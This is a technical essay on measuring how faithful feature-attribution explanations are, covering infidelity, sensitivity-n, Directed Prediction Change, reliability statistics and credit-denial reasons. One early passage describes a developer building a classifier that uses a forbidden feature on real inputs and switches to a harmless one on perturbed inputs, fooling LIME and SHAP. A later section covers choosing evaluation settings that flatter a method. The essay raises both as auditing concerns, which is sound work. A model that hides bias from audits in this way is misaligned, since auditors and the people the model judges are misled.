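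Models in use also receive unusual inputs. In the earlier example of a form with two income fields, an applicant might fill in only one, and the model would then output 11 instead of 2. An auditor would want to know about this fault. Removing one field at a time reveals it, but a test restricted to realistic perturbations would miss it because such perturbations always change both fields together. Likewise, only unrealistic perturbations can distinguish the model with weights 1 and 1 from the one with weights 6 and −4. The second is far more fragile, since a small error in the first field changes its output six times as much.

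This defence works best when the perturbations resemble faults that could occur, such as a blank field, a failed sensor or a covered camera. It is much weaker for a photograph with thousands of scattered black pixels, unless someone expects the model to receive such images.

Relying on unrealistic inputs is also risky when the model's developer may be hiding a bias. Qiu and colleagues cite work showing that a biased classifier can make LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations, because the perturbed inputs differ from the real ones. A developer could build a model that uses a forbidden feature on real applications and switches to a harmless one when the input looks unrealistic. Infidelity measured on the unrealistic inputs would then be lower for the explanation that credits the harmless feature. An auditor who suspects this needs realistic perturbations to detect the bias, as well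 as unrealistic ones to detect the blank-field fault.

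## Whether the scores are repeatable and agree with one another

Infidelity and sensitivity-n cover far more perturbations than anyone could run, so evaluators estimate them from a random sample. Some critics ask whether a second sample would give the same answer, and whether tests meant to measure faithfulness agree with one another.

### How many perturbations are enough

To estimate infidelity, the evaluator draws M perturbations and averages the squared errors. This average typically differs from the true infidelity by about its standard error, s/√M, where s is the standard deviation of the squared errors. Halving the standard error takes four times as many model runs.

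If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the standard deviation of the squared errors, s, is √2 times the infidelity, so the relative error of an estimate from M perturbations is √(2/M). This is about 45% for the 10 perturbations that Captum and Quantus use by default, 20% for 50 perturbations, and 4.5% for the 1,000 that Yeh and colleagues used. The estimate is less precise if a few perturbations produce very large errors.

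Comparing two explanations takes fewer perturbations if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose the output change has a variance of 1. One explanation predicts none of it, and the other correctly predicts a part with a variance of 0.1, so their infidelities are 1 and 0.9. With normal distributions and a separate sample for each explanation, the evaluator needs about 1,450 perturbations per explanation before the gap is twice its standard error. With shared perturbations, about 150 are enough, because much of the random variation affects both estimates equally and cancels.

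For sensitivity-n, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√M, where M is the number of random subsets. A pixel-level correlation of 0.05 therefore needs 1,600 subsets to be two standard errors from zero, and the usual number is 100. Removing tiles or segments instead of pixels requires fewer subsets because it raises the correlation.

Averaging over 1,000 images can make up for having few random draws per image when ranking methods, provided that each image gets its own draws. But a doctor deciding whether to trust the heatmap for a particular scan needs a reliable result for that one image.

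### A deterministic replacement for infidelity

Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, measured the sampling error of infidelity on photographs of skin lesions, which a network classified as malignant or benign. They generated 640 perturbations with Gaussian noise, then drew samples of 20 to 640 from this pool, 64 times for each sample size. The results varied so much that the ranges within one standard deviation of each attribution method's average overlapped strongly. They concluded that a reliable evaluation on these images needs 640 perturbations.

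The experiment can't show that 640 perturbations are enough because, as Iselborn and colleagues acknowledge, samples from one pool overlap, which makes the spread look too small. If they drew without replacement, the measured spread would be about 30% too low at 320 perturbations and exactly zero at 640. The overlapping ranges also don't prove that the ranking of methods is unreliable. If all methods are tested on the same perturbations, their estimates tend to rise and fall together, so the ranking's reliability depends on the spread of the differences between the estimates.

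Iselborn and colleagues wanted to replace infidelity with a form of ranked deletion, which uses no random sampling. Ordinary ranked deletion was unsuitable because it undervalues local scores. They showed this with linear models of the lesion photographs and of credit records with 20 features. The gradient is a correct local explanation of a linear model, but it did only slightly better than random scores under ranked deletion.

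This is because they had standardised the data, so deleting a feature by setting it to zero replaced it with its average. If a feature has a positive weight and a below-average value, deleting it raises the output. The gradient doesn't indicate whether a value is above or below average, so deleting the features with the highest gradient scores may raise the output as often as it lowers it.

Their new metric, Directed Prediction Change (DPC), corrects for direction:

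1. Replace features with their average values, one at a time or in groups, in the order given by the attribution scores.
2. After each step, record the change in the output.
3. Use the sign of the score and the direction in which the feature moved to work out whether the output should have risen or fallen. Count the change in the explanation's favour if the output moved that way, and against it otherwise.
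4. Repeat in the reverse order and measure the area between the two curves, giving the early steps more weight.

The printed formula uses the sign of the feature's new value, which would always be zero with their baseline, but the text makes clear that they mean the direction of the change.

With 20 steps in each order, DPC takes 40 runs of the model per image. The median time for a full evaluation on one graphics processor fell from 5,714 seconds to 577, a speed-up of about ten times. The same runs also give the ordinary deletion result for baseline-oriented scores, while infidelity needs a second set of perturbations for them. The estimated speed-up for both kinds of score together is about 20 times.

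These figures depend on the choice of 640 perturbations. With 40, infidelity would take as many runs as DPC. Iselborn and colleagues also call their metric trustworthy because it is deterministic, but an evaluator can make infidelity repeatable too by saving and reusing the perturbations. Reusing them would not make the sample more representative, and DPC's tests are also limited to one deletion order and its reverse, with one baseline.

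### Whether the replacement measures the same property

Iselborn and colleagues write that DPC measures the same property as infidelity with small noise. The investment model from the first section is a counterexample. All its weights and amounts are positive, so DPC's correction for direction has no effect, and DPC becomes ordinary ranked deletion. Gradient × input beats the gradient on that test because it ranks the investment with the larger effect first. But with noise, the gradient has an infidelity of zero, the best possible score.

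DPC accounts for the direction each feature moves but not the distance. Standardising the data makes typical distances similar across features, which may explain why the gradient scored much better on DPC than the other methods did for both linear models.

The experimental evidence on whether infidelity and DPC agree is mixed. Iselborn and colleagues compared them on 4,744 configurations, each a combination of an attribution method, its settings and a model. About 95% of these were versions of LIME, so they analysed LIME separately. The table gives the rank correlations between the two metrics. Perfect agreement would be −1, because lower infidelity and higher DPC are better. The last column counts the LIME settings that no other setting beat on both metrics.

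| Model | Other methods | LIME | Unbeaten LIME settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 | 9 of 729 |
| Credit records, network | −0.42 | 0.70 | 21 of 729 |
| Skin lesions, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 | 11 of 1,536 |
| Skin lesions, network | −0.42 | −0.64 | 13 of 1,536 |

If two metrics were unrelated, chance alone would leave only about 7 unbeaten settings out of 729 and 8 out of 1,536. The numbers in the last column are all higher, so they are no evidence that the metrics agree about the best settings, although Iselborn and colleagues take their small size as a sign of strong agreement.

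The correlation of 0.70 means that on the credit network the two metrics mostly ranked LIME settings in opposite orders. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the narrow range of the infidelity values and to outliers, which were settings with such strong regularisation that every attribution score was close to zero. Infidelity rated these blank explanations worst, while DPC rated some other explanations even lower. Iselborn and colleagues prefer the DPC result, because users can see that a blank explanation is useless but may believe a wrong one that looks plausible.

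The blank explanations also help to interpret the narrow range. They predict no change in the output, so their infidelity is close to the mean squared change. In the scatter plots for the skin-lesion models, the other LIME settings are within about 1% of this value, so they predicted almost nothing about the response to noise, at least on the scale that LIME returned. One likely reason is that LIME's image scores describe the replacement of whole segments, whereas the noise changed pixels by small amounts. If so, the narrow range reflects a real mismatch between the scores and the test, and more perturbations would not widen it.

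Another mismatch in the experiment is that the explanations describe the logit, while both metrics use the predicted probability. This hardly affects DPC, which uses only the order and signs of the scores, but it can greatly affect infidelity unless the evaluator rescales the predictions.

### Reliability tests from psychology

Doubts about repeatability are older than DPC. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed reliability statistics that psychologists use to check questionnaires and tests. They used four attribution methods, an edge detector that finds outlines in an image without using the network, and a network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They examined ranked deletion, in both orders, and the faithfulness estimate, which removes one pixel at a time. They did not test infidelity or sensitivity-n with larger subsets.

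They treated each image as a rater and asked whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order on every image. Krippendorff's alpha measures this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for ranked deletion of 100 pixels. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked in a similar place for most images. The value for the faithfulness estimate without the edge detector was only 0.04 or 0.09, depending on whether average or random colours replaced the pixels.

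One possible cause of a low alpha is that different methods are best on different images, in which case a good metric should give different rankings. Sampling error could also explain much of the result for the faithfulness estimate. Tomsett and colleagues tested only 100 pixels per image, which gives each correlation an error of about 0.1, and all the average correlations were close to zero. The ranking on a single image would then be mostly due to chance, even if one method was slightly better overall.

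Repeating the test on the same images would have separated these causes. Tomsett and colleagues considered such a test irrelevant because the network and the attribution methods were deterministic. But the evaluation itself used a random selection of pixels and, in one version, random replacement colours. They warn that their results show what can happen with one network and are not general findings about these metrics.

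### Correlations between metrics

Tomsett and colleagues also compared the metrics with one another. The correlation between the faithfulness estimate and ranked deletion ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. They concluded that the two metrics were not necessarily measuring the same thing.

Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 attribution methods and eight image collections, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Their metrics included sensitivity-n, its segment version, and infidelity, which they tested with both a noisy baseline and square removal, using 1,000 perturbations. Most pairs of metrics had low correlations, which they say extends the earlier conclusion to sensitivity-n and infidelity.

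These correlations answer a narrower question than whether two metrics recommend the same method. Both studies took one attribution method at a time and asked whether the images on which it scored well by one metric were those on which it scored well by the other. Gevaert and colleagues then averaged the results over methods. A small invented example shows how this can mislead:

| Method | Infidelity, image 1 | Infidelity, image 2 | Sensitivity-n, image 1 | Sensitivity-n, image 2 |
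|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Method A scores better on both metrics for both images. For each method, however, infidelity is better on the first image and sensitivity-n is better on the second, so the two metrics rank the images in opposite orders. This could easily happen in practice, because infidelity tends to be higher on images where the output changes a lot.

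Sampling noise lowers the correlations further. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ · R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two metrics, meaning the share of each metric's variance across images that is not noise. If the reliabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, two metrics that agree perfectly apart from noise will have a correlation of only 0.4. As the repeated runs by Gevaert and colleagues showed, pixel-level sensitivity-n is especially noisy on large photographs, so its low correlations with other metrics may be partly due to noise.

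Noise and differences between images can't explain all the disagreement, though. On large photographs, the choice of metric affects the choice of method. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which gave coarse heatmaps, did better on some metrics, and methods with finely detailed heatmaps, such as DeepLIFT, did better on others.

Which method scores better also depends on the data. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT results over several reference images, beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs according to most metrics. On MNIST, DeepLIFT did better on most images according to almost all the metrics. DeepSHAP's extra computation is therefore worthwhile only on some data.

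Gevaert and colleagues found no metric that was best everywhere, and advise choosing metrics for each application. If there is no obvious choice, they suggest a pilot study. In their ImageNet example, they ran every metric on 64 images, discarded those with an alpha below 0.3, and kept a set that correlated weakly with one another. They then compared each attribution method with random heatmaps, and finally compared the best methods with one another by the share of images on which each won.

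This procedure avoids running several metrics that give the same information, and the comparison with random heatmaps is a useful minimum standard. But a high alpha shows only that a metric is consistent. A metric that measured how smooth a heatmap is might rank methods the same way on every image and still have nothing to do with the network. In the study by Tomsett and colleagues, the edge detector scored among the best methods when the lowest-ranked pixels were deleted first, although it ignores the network. Selecting metrics with low correlations can also favour noisy ones, since noise lowers correlations.

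### Tests against known answers

To test whether a metric is correct as well as consistent, researchers need explanations whose quality they already know. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) started with correct explanations of a logistic regression, which they computed by multiplying each weight by the feature's value. They then shuffled the explanations among a growing share of the records, which should make a good metric's scores steadily worse.

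Of the three metrics tested, only ablation got steadily worse as the explanations got worse. Ablation is a form of ranked deletion that measures the loss of accuracy over a whole dataset. Prediction gap, which perturbs the top-ranked features and records the average change in the output, sometimes improved instead. The third metric compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with that of other methods' explanations, and it barely changed until half the records had the wrong explanation.

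Barr and colleagues then used the metrics to rank explanations of models trained on four public datasets and found little agreement, which they regard as a warning to the field. But two of the three metrics had already failed the simpler test, so their disagreement with the third, which passed, is unsurprising. The third metric also gives a method a higher score for resembling the others, and Barr and colleagues note that it would probably select a bad explanation if most of the candidates were bad.

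They did not test infidelity, but it should pass on this model if the test uses the logit and enters the scores correctly. Untouched records would have zero infidelity and shuffled ones would usually have a positive value, so the average would rise with the share of shuffled records. However, a linear model is the easiest case because its effects add up exactly.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested infidelity directly, using decision trees. A decision tree predicts by checking one pixel after another, so anyone can see which pixels it used. They trained one tree on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. Each collection had 52,000 images, of which they used 2,000 for the test.

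They built the correct explanation by scoring each pixel that the tree checked on the way to its prediction. The size of each score came from impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at that point in the tree. They reasoned that a good metric should give this explanation a perfect result.

| Metric | Result they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
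| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |
| Ranked deletion of regions | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues left out sensitivity-n because they read it as a property that an explanation either has or lacks, although faithfulness correlation is almost the same measurement at one subset size. None of the four metrics gave a perfect result, and they concluded that all four are too unreliable for real use. They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to off-distribution inputs, which they expected to be more common there.

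Judging by the infidelity values, the impurity scores also weren't in units that predict changes in the output. The labels in these datasets lie between about −0.92 and 0.92, and a regression tree predicts averages of training labels, so its output can change by at most about 1.84. A blank explanation, which predicts no change, therefore can't have an infidelity above about 3.4. The impurity scores, supposedly the perfect explanation, did worse than this on average, and their highest infidelity was 47.8 billion, which means that their predictions were off by about 219,000.

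At least one of the published infidelity figures must also be wrong. With the reported average and maximum, the standard deviation could be at most about 2 billion, but the paper gives 11 billion.

The impurity scores aren't a unique correct answer either, because they depend on the order in which the tree checks the pixels. Suppose two pixels are each switched on in half of the images, independently, and the label is 1 only if both are on. If the tree checks pixel A first and pixel B second, the variance of the labels is 3/16 at the first check and 1/4 at the second. The second check removes more of this variance, so B gets the higher score. A tree that checks B first computes the same function but gives A the higher score. In both trees, removing either pixel from an image with both on lowers the output by 1.

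A faithfulness estimate of 0.78 is therefore not necessarily an error. It measures how closely the scores follow the effects of removing single pixels, and impurity scores need not match those effects exactly. Ranked deletion has no fixed perfect value of 1, because it measures the average fall in the output, which depends on the model.

Even a linear model has more than one correct explanation. Barr and colleagues used each weight multiplied by the feature's value as the correct answer, which is right for a baseline-oriented explanation. Iselborn and colleagues used the weights alone, which is right for a local explanation. Similarly, in AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues used both the supporting pixels and all the relevant pixels as the reference. A metric can fail a known-answer test only because it was designed for a different kind of answer.

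### Consistency checks without a known answer

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) test explanations without choosing a correct one. They use a technique from software testing that checks whether outputs are related in the expected way. For example, if one feature has a higher attribution score than another, shifting it should change the prediction more than shifting the other by the same amount.

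One study tested SHAP and LIME on 16 models for house prices and 27 for wine quality, which were about equally accurate. On house prices, the highest-scored feature had a larger effect than the lowest-scored one in 94% of cases. On wine quality, this was true in 74% of cases for SHAP and 80% for LIME.

The sizes of the scores were less accurate. If one feature's score is twice another's, shifting it should have about twice the effect. For the two highest-scored features, the ratio of scores differed from the ratio of effects by more than the allowed tolerance in 33% to 51% of cases on house prices and about 70% on wine quality. Spieker and colleagues conclude that the sizes are poorly calibrated even where the ranking is right. Ranked deletion and correlation can miss such errors, but infidelity without rescaling penalises them.

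Part of this error may come from the test. SHAP scores measure effects relative to a baseline, but the test shifts every feature by the same amount, which measures local effects. Correct SHAP scores for the investment model would fail the check on sizes, and even the check on ranking, because the investment with the lower score has the steeper slope.

### Disagreement between tests that ask different questions

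Defenders of these metrics can reply that low agreement is a fault only if the metrics are meant to measure the same quantity. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of disagreement, about what faithfulness means, how to specify it for a particular use, and how to estimate it once it is specified. Checking whether measurements converge can settle only disputes about estimation, such as how best to approximate an agreed set of comparison inputs. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreement between faithfulness criteria is about specification.

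If they are right, versions of the same metric should agree with one another better than different metrics do. Gevaert and colleagues found this pattern for ranked deletion on ImageNet. Deleting the highest-ranked pixels gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between versions that replaced them with an average value, a blur or random values. The pattern was weaker for insertion, where random replacement had correlations of 0.54 to 0.62 with the other two. Some of this agreement arises because all the versions change the pixels in the same order.

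The argument that metrics correlate poorly because they measure different things is weaker for pixel-level sensitivity-n on large photographs, where two runs of the same test on the same explanation can give substantially different scores. An evaluator has to reduce this noise before low correlations with other metrics can show that sensitivity-n measures something different.

Recent benchmarks still make such comparisons difficult. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that process documents, reports both infidelity and sensitivity-n. It measures infidelity by adding Gaussian noise to the raw inputs, and sensitivity-n by removing groups of features and adding up their scores. If the two tests give conflicting results for a method, the cause could be the type of perturbation, the grouping of features or the way of comparing predicted and actual changes. An evaluator would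 have to vary these one at a time to find the cause, and repeat each test with new random draws to see how much of the difference is due to chance.

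## The view that each use needs its own test

Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreement between faithfulness tests is about specification. If so, more accurate measurement will not settle it, and an evaluator has to justify choosing one test over another. Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing the test according to how the explanation will be used, and they try the idea on the reasons lenders give for refusing credit.

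### Three choices behind every metric

In their scheme, a metric is defined by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any metric ranks explanations. The table shows six, including two that evaluate a rationale, a set of features picked out as important but not scored.

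| Test | Altered inputs | What counts in favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes from a fixed distribution | Small squared gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets of one size set to the baseline | Falls that follow the summed scores | Correlation |
| Ranked deletion | Top-ranked features replaced, in growing sets | Large fall | Mean |
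| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Large fall | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored, in growing sets | High model score | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale removed | Small fall | One comparison |

The first two tests measure how well the scores predict changes in the output. Ranked deletion and comprehensiveness check whether the output depends on the chosen features, and the last two check whether those features are enough to support it.

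Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but what counts as accurate depends on how its scores are read. They can be read as a forecast of output changes, as a ranking, or as a way to select the top few features. Each metric completes the requirement by testing the scores under one of these readings.

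They also argue that the eight metrics share one standard of accuracy, since all of them check a claim against the model's outputs. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because their scheme includes only metrics that work this way. It excludes tests that retrain the model and tests of whether an explanation matches the network's internal computation. Researchers who favour those tests may disagree about what faithfulness is, not just about how to specify it.

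### A proof that three tests conflict

Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model to show that the choice of test matters. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation best. With all four features present, the model score is 20, and the baseline is zero. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity uses these four removals with equal probability, and the other two tests take the two highest-scored features as the rationale.

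| Attribution scores | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | Features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation matches the four single removals exactly, so its infidelity is zero. The second has errors of 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity, the mean of their squares, is 102/4 = 25.5. The third has errors of 10, 2, 2 and 2, so its infidelity is 112/4 = 28.

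The other two columns have different results because the features interact. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the model score by 2 and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. The explanation with zero infidelity predicts a fall of only 3 for that pair. Features 1 and 2 look important individually, but the model score is only 1 when they are the only features left.

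The model is otherwise ordinary. Adding a feature never lowers its score, and dividing all the numbers by 20 turns the scores into probabilities. But an example built to produce a conflict cannot show how often such conflicts arise in practice.

Some of the conflict would disappear in an additive model. The fall from removing a rationale and the fall from removing everything else would always sum to the same total, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency would have to agree. Infidelity could still differ from both because it depends on the size of the scores. If the same four single-feature effects added up, doubling the correct scores to (24, 6, 4, 2) would leave the best rationale unchanged but give an infidelity of 39.5. That is worse than the 25.5 for (2, 4, 3, 1), which ranks the features incorrectly.

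### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a procedure for choosing these reasons, developed at the bank Wells Fargo:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve. This serves as the baseline.
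2. Take the difference between the applicant and the reference in log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment.
3. Divide this difference among the factors with Shapley values.
4. State the factors with the largest shares.

Nair and colleagues group closely related measures, such as several counts of late payments, into one factor. They do this partly because switching only some of the measures could produce a profile unlike any in the data, and the model is unreliable on such profiles.

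The bank presents this as a way to generate reasons. Shanklin and colleagues show that it ranks possible notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would. The variant replaces random groups of factors with their reference values, then correlates the fall in the log-odds with the share of the notice's factors in each group. It gives the groups the same Shapley weights as KernelSHAP.

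The proof rewrites each factor's Shapley value as

φ_g = c · E[Δ(D) · 1(g in D)] + C

where D is the random group, Δ(D) is the fall from replacing it, and 1(g in D) is 1 if factor g belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The constants c and C are the same for every factor, and c is positive. Averaging over the factors in a notice gives the expected product of the fall and the share replaced. Turning that product into a correlation subtracts one constant and divides by another, and neither depends on which factors the notice names. So the notice with the highest average Shapley value also has the highest correlation.

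This result is not evidence that the bank's reasons are good, because the test is derived from the procedure and the procedure always gets the best score on it. It is useful because it shows two choices that need to be justified, the reference profile and the Shapley weights.

### Two interacting factors left out

An example from Shanklin and colleagues shows why the weights matter. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to short history and high utilisation, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the utilisation figure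 were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

Applying the other tests to the same example produces further answers. The table compares three possible notices.

| Reasons stated | Average Shapley value | Weighted correlation | Fall if both are corrected | Fall if all others are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | **2.75** | **0.69** | 5.5 | **4** |
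| Late payments, utilisation | 2.5 | 0.60 | **7** | 6.5 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 2 | 0.43 | 4 | 5.5 |

The last two columns are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Late payments with utilisation ranks best on comprehensiveness, while the bank's choice ranks best on sufficiency. Ranking factors by their separate effects, as occlusion-1 does, would select the third notice, because credit history and utilisation each score 4. But correcting both lowers the log-odds no more than correcting one.

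Which notice helps most also depends on how far the applicant is from approval. If the log-odds must fall by 3.5, correcting utilisation alone is enough. If they must fall by 6, even correcting both factors in the bank's notice would not be enough.

Shanklin and colleagues don't propose scoring each factor by its separate effect as the replacement rule. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so that rule would give both factors a score of zero.

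### What the law settles

The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), publishes an official interpretation of the notice rule, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under this interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored, and the notice may not omit a principal reason. The notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rule sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. Shanklin and colleagues report that in 2025 the CFPB withdrew separate guidance on complex algorithms, but that the requirements still stand.

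The interpretation does not require a particular method for selecting reasons. It describes two acceptable methods, both of which select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants at or just above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Other methods that produce substantially similar results are also acceptable.

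Both examples assume that each factor has its own score, as in a traditional scorecard that adds up points. In an additive model, the reference profile alone determines every factor's contribution. The interpretation gives no rule for dividing a joint effect, so it does not settle the main question about the Shapley weights.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference profile should be an applicant close to the approval boundary. The notice explains why the application failed, and one of its purposes is to help people qualify next time. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration on simulated data uses the 75th percentile of each predictor. That profile has a 1.6% predicted probability of default, far below the 25% cutoff. One of their refused applicants has a probability of 29.4%. The procedure divides the difference in log-odds between this applicant and the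 reference profile. Only about 7% of that difference lies between the applicant and the cutoff, and the other 93% lies between the cutoff and the reference profile.

Even among references near the boundary, the choice of reference can change which factor is largest. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulate an applicant with a recent serious late payment and 53% utilisation. For the same applicant and model, the largest factor is late payments when the comparison is with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. It is revolving credit, which includes utilisation, when the comparison is with passing applicants whose payment histories are more similar. Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo procedure.

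### The demand for formal correctness

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers usually invent an explanation method and then look for uses, so the method ends up defining the problem it solves. They want researchers instead to start by finding out what users need to know and turning that into a formal problem with a criterion of correctness. Researchers would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers, and only after that improve qualities such as robustness.

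One criterion they propose, the statistical association property, allows a feature a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target, the real-world quantity the model predicts. Their simplest counterexample to current methods has a target y, an unrelated feature x₂, and a feature x₁ = y − x₂. The best model is f = x₁ + x₂, which recovers y exactly by cancelling x₂. In a medical version, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading.

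Infidelity favors scores that violate this criterion. The gradient (1, 1) has zero infidelity for any perturbation distribution, including a realistic one, because it predicts every change in the output. Scores of (1, 0) satisfy the criterion, but their infidelity is σ² under independent noise with standard deviation σ. Haufe and colleagues make the same criticism of removal tests, since removing x₂ makes the model less accurate.

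They are right that a score of 1 for x₂ does not show that x₂ contains any information about y. An auditor who finds a large score for race in a hiring model therefore needs to know whether the model uses race to predict performance or to remove race-related variation from another feature. The score still describes f correctly, because raising x₂ alone by one unit raises the output by one unit. The property is also only a necessary condition. Both (1, 0) and (50, 0) satisfy it, so it cannot replace a test of the sizes of the scores.

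The legal requirement for credit notices is closer to infidelity on this point. The lender must disclose the factors it scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. An explanation that left out a heavily weighted factor because it had no association with default could break that rule.

The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Haufe and colleagues accept several notions of correctness, depending on what people need to know, and concede that no formal proof can show that a formalisation matches those needs. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation more strictly, as "provably correct" information that measurably helps someone understand, but it also ties the definition to an audience, a context and a goal. The remaining disagreement is about whether a description of the model alone can serve most purposes. Haufe and colleagues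 say it cannot, because diagnosing a model or making a scientific discovery also requires knowledge of how the data arose.

### Choosing the test that flatters

If different uses justify different tests, a developer can look for a use whose test favours a particular method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show how much room there is to favour a method even within one test. They ran ranked deletion on three attribution methods with 18 combinations of common settings, varying the number of pixels removed at each step, what replaced them, and whether the scores were normalised. They then searched for the combination that most favoured each method.

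On MNIST, replacing pixels with uniform noise gave the gradient the best score, 20.23 against 23.94 for KernelSHAP and 25.19 for LRP, where lower is better. Replacing them with a blur put LRP first, with 19.31 against 22.96 for the gradient. On a set of chest X-rays, the search could find a combination that ranked any of the three methods first. On ImageNet, the gradient stayed first in every combination that the search selected. These results concern ranked deletion, but the reversal that Gajewski and colleagues found between uniform and black baselines shows that faithfulness correlation has the same weakness.

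Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every acceptable setting and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to exploit one favorable setting, but they acknowledge that someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable, and that a poor choice could make manipulation easier. The average can also hide the result a user needs. For example, an engineer worried about sensor noise gains little from an average rank that includes the effects of blurring.

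### Stating the test and its reason in advance

One safeguard is to publish the perturbation distribution before running the comparison, which prevents an evaluator from trying 18 settings and reporting one. The evaluator could still choose a distribution already known to favor a method, such as the Gaussian noise for which SmoothGrad is optimal. The evaluator therefore also needs to justify the choice by how the explanation will be used, with a reason that would apply equally if a rival method stood to gain. For example, an evaluator could justify the noise level by the amount of noise the camera produces, but not by its use in earlier papers.

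Current reporting standards require less. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It covers the model output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the number of samples and random seeds, known failure modes, and at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Its item on perturbations covers only those used to compute the attribution, and its item on metrics does not require evaluators to explain why they chose a particular one. A study could satisfy every item and still report only the faithfulness test that gave the best result. Shanklin and colleagues would also require studies to report the three choices behind the metric and justify each one.

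For infidelity or sensitivity-n, a report that lets readers check for a flattering choice would include:

- what the scores claim, who will use them, and why these perturbations test that claim;
- the kind and size of the perturbations, any replacement values, and the grouping of features;
- whether the scores are local or baseline-oriented, and whether the evaluator rescaled them;
- which of the compared methods are optimal by construction under these perturbations;
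- the result for an explanation that scores every feature zero, and for the best additive scores on held-out perturbations;
- the uncertainty in the differences between methods;
- the result under a second perturbation distribution, also chosen in advance.

A good reason for choosing a test can still leave several tests to choose from. Sudjianto and Burakov used two comparison groups, both made up of applicants who passed, so a lender could defend either one. If the lender had to fix the rule for choosing the group before making any decisions, and apply it to everyone, it could not select a convenient reason applicant by applicant. The rule could still favour convenient reasons overall, so an outside auditor would need to run the alternatives.

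The auditor can then see which reasons depend on the choice. In the four-factor example, the preferred notice includes late payments whether it is chosen by the bank's ranking, comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Under comprehensiveness, inquiries drop out and either utilisation or credit history replaces them.
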